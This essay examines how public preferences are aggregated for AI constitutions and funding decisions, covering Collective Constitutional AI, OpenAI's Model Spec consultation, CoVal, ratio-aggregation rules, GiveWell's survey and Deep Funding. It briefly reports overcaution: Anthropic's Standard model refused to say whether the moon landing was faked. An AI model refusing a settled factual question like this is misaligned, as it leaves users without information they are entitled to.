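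A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the company's tools could not track. The researchers admitted only people who reported recently discussing generative AI with friends or family and reading news about it, because participants in pilot runs without this filter had written off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. However, hearing of ChatGPT takes much less engagement than both discussing generative AI and reading news about it.

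Participants started from 21 seed statements that the researchers had written or adapted, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. They had to cast 30 votes before they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the conversation alone, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an earlier account of the same experiment. The project removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything it judged irrelevant or technically infeasible, leaving 275 statements.

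Moderation on this scale also removed substantive views about how AI should behave. For example, the moderators took out "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot can't report anything and a constitution can't give it that ability. That is a sensible reason, but it meant the view never reached the final scoring.

Polis found two opinion groups among the participants. Neither a statement putting the common good above individual rights nor one putting individual liberty above collective welfare had enough support across the two groups to be included. Other proposals, including one that AI should be an ordained minister, failed because few people in either group liked them.

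### What a score of 0.723 means

The researchers had no natural cut-off for choosing which of the public's statements to include, so they matched the length of Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it, then took the public's statements from the highest score downward until these also contained 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose that length because they knew the training method worked with a document of that size. If Anthropic's staff had written a shorter constitution, the public's principles would have needed a higher score to be included.

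With two groups equally in favour, a threshold of 0.723 requires about 85 percent agreement in each (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225). With three, it would have required about 90 percent in each. Unequal support can also pass, such as 95 percent and 77 percent, but no group can be below 72.3 percent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which understates the threshold, since a statement with 51 percent support could not pass. The description is still partly right, because the model could be trained on a principle that up to 27 percent of a group did not support, and a minority that the clustering did not separate had no veto.

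The cut-off also fell among statements whose scores were too close to rank reliably. The median score was 0.70. If all 38,252 votes went to the 275 surviving statements, each had about 139 votes, or roughly 70 per group. (The paper reports an average of 34 votes per person, which implies about 124 per statement. The higher total may include votes from participants whom the researchers later removed.) With 70 votes in each group, a score near the cut-off has a standard error of about 0.05 from chance alone. A statement at 0.70 and one at 0.73 were therefore practically tied, but only one of them got into the constitution.

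It's unclear whether these scores included Polis's pseudo-counts. Huang and colleagues cite the Polis formula, which includes them, but also explain what a score of exactly 0 would mean, which pseudo-counts make impossible. The reported scores, from 0.04 to 0.96, are possible either way. The difference was probably small. In a group of 70 voters with 85 percent agreement, pseudo-counts lower the estimate by about one percentage point, and the score falls from 0.72 to 0.71. Most statements near the cut-off would fall by a similar amount, so their order would hardly change. Pseudo-counts matter more for statements that arrived late and collected few votes. With ten votes in each group, a statement needs 18 agreements out of 20 to reach 0.723 without pseudo-counts, and 19 with them.

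The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Training treated all the principles equally, whether they had scored 0.96 or only just passed. Because of the merging, an idea that many people had proposed independently counted no more than one person's idea. Not every participant had seen what others had already proposed, so the number of repeats depended partly on what people saw. But Anthropic conceded that keeping the repeats would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and the team was not sure it had made the right choice.

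### How the trained model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model was trained on the participants' principles and the Standard model on Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its principles encouraged good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

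| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points (± 9) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points (± 9) | 0 | 22 |

Elo points come from people comparing two models' answers and choosing the one they prefer. A gap of 22 points means raters would choose the Standard model about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues describe this gap as barely statistically significant, while the 2023 account reported no significant difference. Huang and colleagues also treat the score as harmlessness in their text but label it harmfulness in their table. Either way, the public's rules made the model at most slightly worse.

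The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers used a test called BBQ, which asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them and measures how often a model relies on stereotypes. The Public model had lower bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and nationality, and the improvement was especially large for disability. The principle about accessibility may explain that improvement, but nobody tested this by training a model without it.

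On political questions, both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. The Public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of every political group than the Standard model's were, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. But it was more willing to answer questions that evidence can settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained at length why it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

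The experiment shows that a public constitution can produce a usable model, and perhaps a less biased one. It doesn't show that group-aware consensus was the right aggregation rule, because the researchers didn't train a third model on the statements with the highest simple approval. The two rules would probably have selected similar statements, because voters weren't very divided. For the median statement, agree and disagree votes were 75 percentage points apart.

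Some of that consensus may also hide disagreement. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed open-ended descriptions of how an AI should behave from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most popular value, at 49 percent, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources for every claim, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted the model to state unpopular views. Deciding which values an answer mentions is subjective, and two human coders agreed only moderately. Still, a vote on "AI should be truthful" could score above 0.9 without resolving this disagreement, and smoothing can't correct that. The paper also cites a consultation in which people broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible, but Nigerian participants took this to mean good-quality output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean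 personalisation.

Principles can also conflict with each other, and the constitution had no rule for which should take priority. Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model.

### OpenAI asks about answers instead of rules

Asking people about specific answers is one way to avoid vague wording. OpenAI did this in 2025 to test its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good answer.

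OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. This figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

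The researchers tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The automated method can handle far more people, but it missed some of what the researcher caught. In one conversation, only the researcher inferred that people would want a model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent.

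OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also gave substantial support to allowing more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It deferred a request to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

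OpenAI accepted a clarification but did not adopt the two requests that would have loosened its policy. It had a fair argument for this, since participants judged one answer at a time and the study had not asked them to consider what happens when a model writes millions of tailored messages. Still, the company's review affected the outcome more than any formula for combining the rankings did. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so it's hard to know whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

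### Combining criteria that the crowd wrote

The same study produced a public dataset for testing other rules. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt, such as "present arguments for and against", from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. Language models then filtered out unclear, contradictory or irrelevant entries, which left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

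The full version of the dataset keeps all of these criteria, including those that conflict. To score an answer, it adds up the contributions of the criteria that the answer meets:

contribution = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

It then divides the total by the highest score any answer could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but a criterion needs sixteen times as many raters to get twice the weight.

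This weighting penalizes criteria with few ratings much less than smoothing would, which matters because each new criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it. If that person gives it 10, it contributes 10 × 1 = 10, the same as a ready-made criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average (5 × 2 = 10). Smoothing both averages towards zero with a prior worth two votes would give 3.3 for the new criterion and 4.4 for the ready-made one. The average prompt had 15.4 criteria. If six of those were ready-made, more than half of the criteria depended on one person's rating.

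Averaging signed ratings also hides conflict. If half the raters give a criterion +10 and the other half give it −10, it contributes nothing, just as if nobody cared about it.

A shorter version, called CoVal-core, keeps up to four criteria for each prompt. Language models, with human review, reword all the criteria as positive instructions, merge those that overlap, adjust their scores, and then look for the highest-rated ones that are compatible. Ranking by average alone would put a criterion that only its author rated, at 10, above one that 16 people rated 9, so the results depend heavily on how the scores are adjusted during merging. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted the Islamic context. Neither request appears in the short version. Hitzig and colleagues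 acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank three answers to each prompt they saw from a set of 140. The answers were the crowd's earlier favourite, a version of it rewritten to meet the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different scores, raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's average ranking, with the full version ordering 75 percent of pairs correctly and the short version 76 percent.

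The gap between those figures is unsurprising, because individuals disagree with each other and no single score can match them all. The two versions did equally well even though CoVal-core only counts how many of its criteria an answer meets, without ratings or fourth roots, so the exact weighting made little difference for these answers. Weighting could matter more when answers differ on the criteria that divide people.

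### When a vote is worth rigging

Public input of this kind is spreading. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a web tool the organization has built that lets any community write a constitution for an open model, again using group-aware consensus. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

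Participants so far have had little reason to misreport their preferences, because one person's votes barely affected the outcome and nobody stood to gain money from a particular rule. We therefore can't infer from the good results how well these aggregation rules would work if a company, a political party or a campaign group strongly wanted to include or exclude a certain principle.

Group-aware consensus looks vulnerable to coordinated voting. Suppose 1,000 sincere participants form two equal groups and 90 percent of each support a principle, so it scores 0.81. Then 50 coordinated accounts join and vote against it. If the software places them all in one of the existing groups, the score falls to about 0.74, which would still have passed the cut-off of 0.723. If it treats them as a third group, the score falls below 0.02. The accounts can make this more likely by voting identically on every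 statement and differently from everyone else. Less than 5 percent of the participants could then block any principle they chose.

Anthropic's experiment had some protection because a survey company chose who took part. On an open website, one person could create all 50 accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack. Organisers could fix the groups in advance, as Remesh's users typically do, but they would then have to check who belongs to which group.

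The CoVal formula can be manipulated in a different way. Someone who cares only mildly about an answer could write several criteria and rate each one 10, giving each as much weight as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average. The ends of the rating scale cap this exaggeration, since a person whose honest rating is 5 can at most double it. Ratio reports usually have no such limit.

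## How should extreme ratios be combined?

The five stakeholders in the earlier example valued A at 2, 2, 3, 4 and 999 times as much as B. The mean of these ratios is 202, which gives A 99.5 percent of the budget. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n reports together and takes the nth root, is less sensitive to extreme reports. Here it is the fifth root of 47,952, or about 8.6, which gives A about 90 percent. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the same answer.

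The table compares these two with the median and with a mean taken after a cap, which counts any ratio above 10 as 10 and any ratio below one tenth as one tenth.

| Rule | Combined ratio | A's budget share | Ratio if people report B as a fraction of A | Ratio if the fifth report is 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 202 | 99.5% | 3.2 | 2,000 |
| Geometric mean | 8.6 | 89.6% | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Median | 3 | 75% | 3 | 3 |
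| Mean after a cap at 10 | 4.2 | 80.8% | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The plain mean still fails when the question is turned round, giving 3.2 instead of 202. A cap shrinks this problem without curing it, since the capped mean is still 4.2 one way and 3.0 the other. The geometric mean and the median pass. (With an even number of reports, the median passes only if the two middle ones are averaged geometrically.)

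The geometric mean reduces the influence of a very large report but does not cap it. Each extra zero on the fifth report multiplies the result by about 1.6, and a report of seven billion would bring the result back to 202. A report of zero also causes a problem. If one stakeholder says that A is worth nothing, the product is zero and A gets no money, whatever the other four say.

### When medians contradict each other

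With two options, the median looks like the safest choice. With three, it can produce nonsense. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, imagined a society setting exchange rates between environmental harms, such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as one gallon of gasoline. In their example, three voters compare clearing an acre of forest, using a gallon of gasoline and producing a bag of trash:

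| | Acre of forest, in gallons | Gallon of gasoline, in bags | Acre of forest, in bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |
| Geometric mean | 182 | 1.82 | 330 |

Each voter's numbers are consistent because the first times the second equals the third, but the medians are inconsistent because 200 times 2 is 400, not 300. An official who relied on the medians could exchange 300 bags of trash for one acre of clearing, the acre for 200 gallons of gasoline, and the gasoline for 400 bags of trash. Each exchange looks neutral, but the official ends up with 100 more bags than at the start. This happens because a different voter supplies the median in each column.

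The geometric means multiply consistently (182 × 1.82 is 330, allowing for rounding). This is because logarithms turn products into sums, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, at least when everyone has rated every pair. However, one person's extreme ratings can shift the geometric mean a lot. The median limits that person's influence, but it can produce ratios that are inconsistent with each other.

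Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, looked for a rule that keeps as much of the median as consistency allows. The obvious candidate picks the consistent set of rates with the smallest sum of absolute differences from the votes. In the example, it gives 200, 1.5 and 300. But if the voters measure forest in a unit 10,000 times smaller, the rate between gasoline and trash moves from 1.5 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about either. This happens because large numbers dominate the sum, and the units determine which numbers are large.

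Their answer, the logarithmic distance-based rule, measures the distances in logarithms. Each option a gets a score q(a), and the exchange rate between a and b is e raised to the power q(a) − q(b). Any set of scores gives consistent rates, because differences between scores add up. If t is voter i's rate for a pair, the rule chooses the scores that minimise the sum, over all voters and pairs, of

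|q(a) − q(b) − log t|

A computer can solve this as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation in which every formula is a weighted sum. The program gives each voter and pair a variable d, and then solves:

minimise the sum of all the d's, subject to
d ≥ q(a) − q(b) − log t
d ≥ log t − q(a) + q(b)

Minimising pushes each d down until it equals the larger of the two right-hand sides, which is the absolute difference.

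The rule doesn't produce a single answer for the three voters above. The median rates are inconsistent by a factor of 4/3, so at least one has to change. Moving any one of them off its median takes it away from two voters and towards one, so the total disagreement with the voters is the same whichever rate changes. The rates 150, 2 and 300 tie with 200, 1.5 and 300, and with 200, 2 and 400. Splitting the gap evenly across the three rates also ties, and in this example it gives the geometric means. A working system would need a tie-break, which here would decide whether an acre of forest is worth 300 bags of trash or 400.

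Conitzer and colleagues support the rule with a theorem about distance-based rules, which apply some function g to every rate and add up the distances |g(rate) − g(vote)|. They prove that the logarithmic version is the only one that meets two conditions. With two options, it must pick the median and nothing else. It must also satisfy a strong form of independence from units, under which multiplying two rates by the same number k leaves the distance between them unchanged:

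|g(kx) − g(ky)| = |g(x) − g(y)|

We can set g(1) to zero without changing any distances, and this condition then implies that g(kx) = g(k) + g(x). Among functions that always rise or always fall, only multiples of the logarithm turn products into sums this way.

The theorem gives anyone who already wants the median a good reason to use logarithms. The geometric mean, which minimises squared distances between logarithms, is also independent of units. The theorem excludes it only because it doesn't pick the median, so this is no argument against using it. Conitzer and colleagues also show that their rule gives the most likely true rates if voters' errors follow a certain distribution in which large errors are fairly common. If errors in the logarithms followed a bell curve instead, the geometric mean would be the better estimate. Where there is no true rate to estimate, the choice depends on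 how much power one person should have.

The result is practical to compute. In simulations with up to 20 activities or 100 voters, a simple shortcut did as well as the linear program and ran faster. It repeatedly resets one option's score to the median of what the votes imply, given the other scores. Conitzer and colleagues built an example where this shortcut gets stuck. In *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019) showed that the task is equivalent to a well-studied network flow problem, which gave them a faster exact method aimed at problems with thousands of options. They suggest using the rule in AI systems that make moral decisions from data on human judgments, where one person might value the life of a 20-year-old at 1.5 times that of a 50-year-old and another at 1.1 times.

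Of these rules, only the plain mean gives the same result whether voters judge an option as a whole or in parts. In an example from the 2015 paper, gasoline does harm through global warming and through dependence on imported energy. Three voters equate these two harms with 2 and 1 bags of trash, 1 and 2, and 1 and 1. The median for each harm is 1, so the total for gasoline is 2 bags. If the voters judge gasoline as a whole, their totals are 3, 3 and 2, and the median is 3. The mean is 2.67 either way. Under the median, whoever decides how finely to divide the options can therefore change the result from 2 bags to 3.

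Conitzer and colleagues left open whether voters could gain by misreporting their rates under the logarithmic rule. The median protects against this when there are only two options, but that protection doesn't automatically extend to more options, because a report about trash and forest can then also move the rate between gasoline and trash.

### How hard one report can pull

These rules differ in how much a report influences the result as its distance from that result grows. Measured in doublings (base-2 logarithms), the five reports are 1, 1, 1.58, 2 and 9.96.

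Minimising squared errors on a log scale gives the geometric mean. Each report's influence is proportional to its distance from the result, so every time the fifth stakeholder doubles their ratio, the result rises by a fifth of a doubling, without limit. If we minimise absolute errors instead, every report has the same influence however far away it is, and the result is the median, with as many reports above it as below.

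Huber loss combines the two. It is squared up to a chosen cut-off and linear beyond it, so a report's pull grows with its distance from the combined ratio until the cut-off, then stays constant. With a cut-off of one doubling, the five stakeholders' combined ratio is 3.1 and A gets 75.8 percent. The geometric mean would give the same result if the fifth person had said 6.3, which is twice the combined ratio. The fifth person's report would have the same effect whether it was 50 or five million. A cut-off of two doublings gives A 78.8 percent, and three gives 81.6 percent.

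Huber loss uses more of the information in the ordinary reports than the median does. If the stakeholder who said 3 changes to 4, the median raises A's share from 75 to 80 percent, while Huber loss with a cut-off of one doubling raises it by only 1.3 points. When errors follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57 percent more reports than the mean for the same precision, while Huber loss with a standard cut-off needs only about 5 percent more.

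Trimming and clipping are cruder and easier to explain to participants. Trimming drops equal numbers of reports from the top and the bottom. Dropping one from each end leaves 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 3. Clipping moves extreme reports to a limit. If the limits are the second-lowest and second-highest reports, the five reports become 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, also with a mean of 3. Both methods protect against only as many extreme reports as they drop or move at each end. If the person who said 4 also switched to 999, trimming would leave 2, 3 and 999, and A would get 99.7 percent, while the median would still be 3.

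Deleting only the reports that look strange is much worse. Without the 999, the geometric mean of the other four reports is 2.6 and A gets 72.5 percent. If the fifth stakeholder had said 4, A would have got 74.1 percent. A's strongest supporter would therefore have lowered A's share by stating a strong preference, even a sincere one. Anyone who knew the deletion limit would report a number just below it.

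Someone still has to choose the cap, and that choice can matter more than the rule. With a cap of 5, the plain mean gives A 76 percent of the money, and with a cap of 100 it gives A 96 percent. Organisers who set the cap after reading the reports can therefore largely decide who wins.

One defensible limit comes from the decision being made. If the smallest grant is 1 percent of the budget, no split can be more lopsided than 99 to 1, so counting 999 as 99 takes away nothing the person could have obtained. The cap works better when the logarithms of the ratios are averaged. A cap of 99 leaves the plain mean at 22, or 96 percent for A, but lowers the geometric mean to 5.4, or 84 percent.

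The spread of the reports can also set the cut-off. Here, the median distance of the five reports from their median is 0.58 doublings. Statisticians usually multiply this by 1.48, to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and then by 1.345. The cut-off is then 1.17 doublings, and Huber loss gives A 76.3 percent. But if three of the five people report the same number, the median distance is zero and the rule treats everyone else as an outlier. A coordinated group could do this on purpose.

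### Few ratings on private scales

All these remedies depend on a fair number of people answering the same question. On Tournesol, a website where volunteers judge which online videos a recommender should promote, there are far more videos than anyone can rate. If only one person has rated a video, that person's score is both the mean and the median, so neither rule offers any protection.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore limit influence directly. They require that removing any one voter's ratings changes no option's score by more than a fixed amount L. A group of 20 manipulators can then shift a score by at most 20 × L. Their first rule adds a penalty to the median. If θ stands for each rating, it chooses the score z that minimises

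z² / 2L + the sum of |z − θ| over all the ratings

The penalty pulls the score towards zero, while each rating pulls it towards itself with the same constant force, enough to move the score by at most L. With L set to 1, a single rating of 10 produces a score of 1, three produce 3, and ten produce 10. Further ratings of 10 leave the score there. This is a form of smoothing with a prior of zero. For the five stakeholders, the score measured in doublings is 1, so A is worth twice as much as B and gets 67 percent of the money.

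Their second rule moves towards the plain mean as more people vote. It clips each rating to within L × n / 4 of a penalised median, where n is the number of voters, and averages the results. The limit can safely loosen as n grows because each voter's weight in the average shrinks at the same rate. One voter can change the clipped average by at most L/2 and move the centre and width of the clipping range by at most L/4 each, so their total effect is at most L. If all ratings lie between −10 and 10 and L is 1, the rule becomes the ordinary mean once 80 people have voted. With the five stakeholders, it clips 999 to 4.8, and A gets 75 percent.

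A fixed cap reduces strong opinions even when thousands of people share them, whereas a limit on each voter's influence counts them in full once enough people share them. But under that limit, an honest specialist who is the only person to rate something has no more influence than a troll. The limit also does little if one person can open 50 accounts.

Reviewers may also use different private scales, so that one says "100 times" where another would say "5 times" for the same strength of feeling. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, everyone agrees that four options deserve −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters rate only the first three and report −3, −2 and 0. The other half rate only the last three and report 0, 4 and 6. The true gaps between neighbouring options are 1, 2 and 1, but averaging each option's ratings gives gaps of 2, 3 and 4.

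Stretching each voter's ratings to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because the voters rated different options. The gaps become 0.17, 0.67 and 0.17, which exaggerates the middle one. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule can reliably recover even a unanimous view if it rescales each voter's ratings in isolation. Voters have to be compared on options they have both rated. Here both groups rated the second and third options, which the first group put 2 points apart and the second put 4 points apart. Halving the second group's ratings and shifting them down by 2 restores the true gaps.

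Rescaling helps somewhat with the 999, provided the fifth stakeholder has compared other options too. If that person says "999 times" about everything, it is probably just how they use numbers, but if they normally say 2 or 3, the 999 is evidence of an unusually strong preference. However, rescaling assumes that nobody cares more than anyone else, which would be unfair to the dialysis patient, who has more at stake than the other four.

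Tournesol also has to turn each person's comparisons into scores before combining people. In *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model, which infers the strengths of options from pairwise choices, so that people can also say by how much one option wins. They prove that one comparison can have only a limited effect on the scores if the answers have a maximum and the scores start from a bell-shaped prior. The limit is proportional to the maximum answer and to the variance of the prior. The guarantee requires both the maximum and the prior. Tournesol uses both, with 21 possible answers for each comparison, so one mistaken answer can change a video's score only by a limited amount.

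### When people refuse to name a ratio

An extreme ratio can be a mistake, a tactic or an honest statement that no trade is acceptable. People have the clearest motive to exaggerate tactically when their ratios influence how money is distributed, as jurors' ratios do in Ethereum's Deep Funding. Honest refusals are easier to identify in surveys, because respondents have little to gain from exaggerating.

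GiveWell, an American nonprofit that recommends charities, has to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that give cash to poor families. It paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people in communities like those the charities serve. In 2019, IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people on very low incomes in Kenya and Ghana. In one question, Program A saved six children and gave $1,000 to each of five families, while Program B saved five children and gave $1,000 to each of ten families. Interviewers varied the number of cash transfers to find the number at which each person switched to the programme with more cash.

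Many never did. According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), 38 percent always chose to save the extra child, even against $10 million in cash transfers, and 8 percent always chose the cash. The other 54 percent switched at some point, about half of them at $30,000 or less. IDinsight converted such figures into the number of people whose consumption could be doubled for a year, at $286 each, an assumption that GiveWell had not yet vetted. The answer depends almost entirely on what happens to the 38 percent:

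| Treatment of those who refused any amount of cash | Value of saving a young child | People whose consumption could double for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, and take the median of those who switched | about $30,000 | about 105 |
| Include them in IDinsight's statistical model | $91,049 | 318 |
| Count each refusal as $10 million, and take the mean | at least $3.8 million | at least 13,000 |

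The last figure is a minimum because it assumes that everyone else values a life at nothing. The $10 million is also arbitrary, because it is just where the interviewers stopped. If they had gone on to $100 million and the same people had still refused, the mean would have risen by a factor of about 10 and the geometric mean by a factor of 2.4. If those who always chose cash count as valuing a life at zero, the geometric mean is zero.

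The median handles refusals better, because they only have to be ranked at the top. Across both countries, the median is above $30,000 but finite. When more than half of the people refuse, however, there is no finite median. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024), the journal article on the survey, reports that this happened in Ghana, where 52.1 percent refused, compared with 23.8 percent in Kenya. The statistical model does give an estimate for Ghana, 200.9 cash transfers of $1,000 for each life, against 14.5 for Kenya. But the standard error for Ghana is 1,352 transfers, almost seven times the estimate, so the estimate is close to meaningless. The model describes people who reject exchange rates poorly, because it assumes that everyone shares one rate and deviates from it by chance.

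The same assumption led to a stranger result when IDinsight asked about saving people of different ages. Respondents chose the young so consistently that the model's estimated value for saving people over 40 was negative, as though their deaths were a benefit. Redfern and colleagues found no sign in their interviews that anyone held this view, and advise against taking the number literally.

Simple confusion can't explain most of the refusals. When one programme was better in every respect, 95.3 percent of respondents chose it, and 92.1 percent passed a consistency test. One woman in Kenya told the interviewers that life "is very important and cannot be valued using cash". But Redfern and colleagues report that some people refused because they doubted that the cash would be properly handed out or well spent, which is a judgment about the programme rather than the worth of a life. GiveWell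 also suspects that some respondents didn't want to seem callous.

In 2025, IDinsight tried to separate these motives in pilots in Kenya and India, described in *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. Interviewers gave people time to think, asked them to explain the question back, and used rewards designed to encourage honest answers. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of cash transfers would change their minds, much as in 2019. When the alternative to cash was access to contraception for a young woman, nearly everyone refused. Many cited moral duty, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*. Refusals that persist across six years and several methods are unlikely to be just noise, although the pilots were small and every choice was hypothetical.

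Whether people refuse to trade lives for cash also depends on the question. In the 2019 survey, the same people said they would pay an average of about $204 for a medicine that cut a child's risk of death by 5 in 1,000, which implies a value of roughly $41,000 for a child's life. So at least some people who reject a direct trade between lives and cash will put a price on a small risk. But this does not establish $41,000 as their true valuation, because the result can depend on the size of the risk reduction. In an earlier pilot, people would pay only twice as much for a vaccine that was 30 times as effective, so using the more effective vaccine would have cut the implied value of a life to a fifteenth.

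GiveWell chose not to take the refusals literally. GiveWell (2020) accepts that a value above $10 million might be someone's true preference, but calls it unhelpful for allocating resources and "an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence to support it". After the survey, GiveWell had already raised the value of saving a young child from about 48 doublings of consumption to 100, partly for other reasons, and it kept roughly that level. The ratio was 116 in GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, which acknowledges that how people who never switch are treated greatly affects its model.

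GiveWell's 116 is far closer to the figure that leaves the refusers out than to any that counts them in full. An organisation with a limited budget does need a finite number, though, and GiveWell is open about how it reached this one. If GiveWell instead averaged everyone's ideal budget split, a refusal would have a definite weight without GiveWell inventing a price for it. Someone who won't trade lives for cash wants all the money to go to saving lives, so the 38 percent who refused would secure at least 38 percent of the budget for that purpose. But GiveWell can't use budget shares to judge whether a programme that saves one life for $5,000 is better than one that doubles the incomes of 20 people for the same money. That comparison requires an exchange rate, which these respondents declined to give.

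## What happened when jurors' ratios steered real money?

GiveWell's respondents made hypothetical choices, but jurors' ratios in Deep Funding help decide who gets actual grants. Deep Funding pays open-source software projects that support Ethereum, a blockchain network, and grew out of an idea by Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders. Each juror compares two repositories (the online folders that hold a project's code), says which is worth more to Ethereum, and adds a multiple, such as "five times". A few dozen experts can't compare thousands of repositories, so AI models or traders predict what the jury would say about each one, and the scheme divides the money according to those predictions.

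According to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding Visual Guide*, the first trial had $170,000 for repositories and $80,000 in prizes for model builders. Thirty models competed in 2025, and the organisers divided the repository money according to the winning model's predictions. The second round has $350,000 for 98 repositories and is part of GG24, Gitcoin's 24th grants round.

### From multiples to budget shares

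Like the logarithmic rule of Conitzer and colleagues, Deep Funding gives each option a score, choosing the scores so that their differences match the logarithms of the jurors' multiples as closely as possible overall. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results to get the budget shares.

The trial's contest for model builders squared the errors, while the GG24 contest uses Huber loss, which limits the influence of very large errors. For a while the organisers used both. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, reports that a prediction market run alongside the 2025 contest already used Huber loss, so one jury produced two official sets of weights.

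Suppose two jurors say A is worth twice as much as B, two more say B is worth twice as much as C, and a fifth says A is worth 999 times as much as C. The first four reports imply that A is worth 4 times as much as C. The table uses a Huber cut-off of one doubling.

| Method | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four jurors only | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Squared error, fifth juror says 999 | 87.6% | 11.0% | 1.4% |
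| Huber loss, fifth juror says 999 | 67.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Squared error, fifth juror says a million | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.05% |
| Huber loss, fifth juror says a million | 67.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |

The fifth juror never mentioned B, but B's share still falls, because the fit has to reconcile all the reports at once.

Huber loss limits the influence of each comparison but not the total influence of each juror, so someone who makes 17 comparisons and exaggerates in all of them skews the result 17 times. Like the median, it also gives no protection where there is only one report. If only the fifth juror had judged C, both methods would have used the 999 unchanged.

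### What the trial jurors reported

Counts of the trial's comparisons range from 374 to 700, mostly because they cover different parts of the data. Allan Niemerg, in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, gives about 650 comparisons by 45 jurors over roughly nine months. The organisers' status report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, gives 700. The public file has 628 rows, possibly because the organisers kept some comparisons in reserve. Contestants could use 407 of the 628, and the other 221 decided the final ranking. Only 374 of the 407 compared two of the 45 repositories in the contest. An earlier count of 611, up to the end of March 2025, isn't directly comparable because it includes 209 judgments about dependencies, the outside software that a project relies on.

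Niemerg found that jurors stated a median multiple of 5, while the median ratio between projects in the best consistent fit was 1.8. Niemerg concluded that jurors overestimated differences by a factor of roughly three, partly because they had no reference point for a reasonable multiple.

Honest disagreement, rather than exaggeration, may be the main cause of the gap Niemerg found. In 40 percent of cases, jurors disagreed about which project was worth more, and opposite reports cancel out when a fit averages logarithms. If two randomly chosen jurors disagree that often, about 72 percent of jurors must favor the same project. If every juror sincerely says their preferred project is worth five times the other, the average logarithm is (0.72 − 0.28) × log 5, which converts back to a ratio of about 2. Honest disagreement alone could therefore produce a gap almost as large as Niemerg's.

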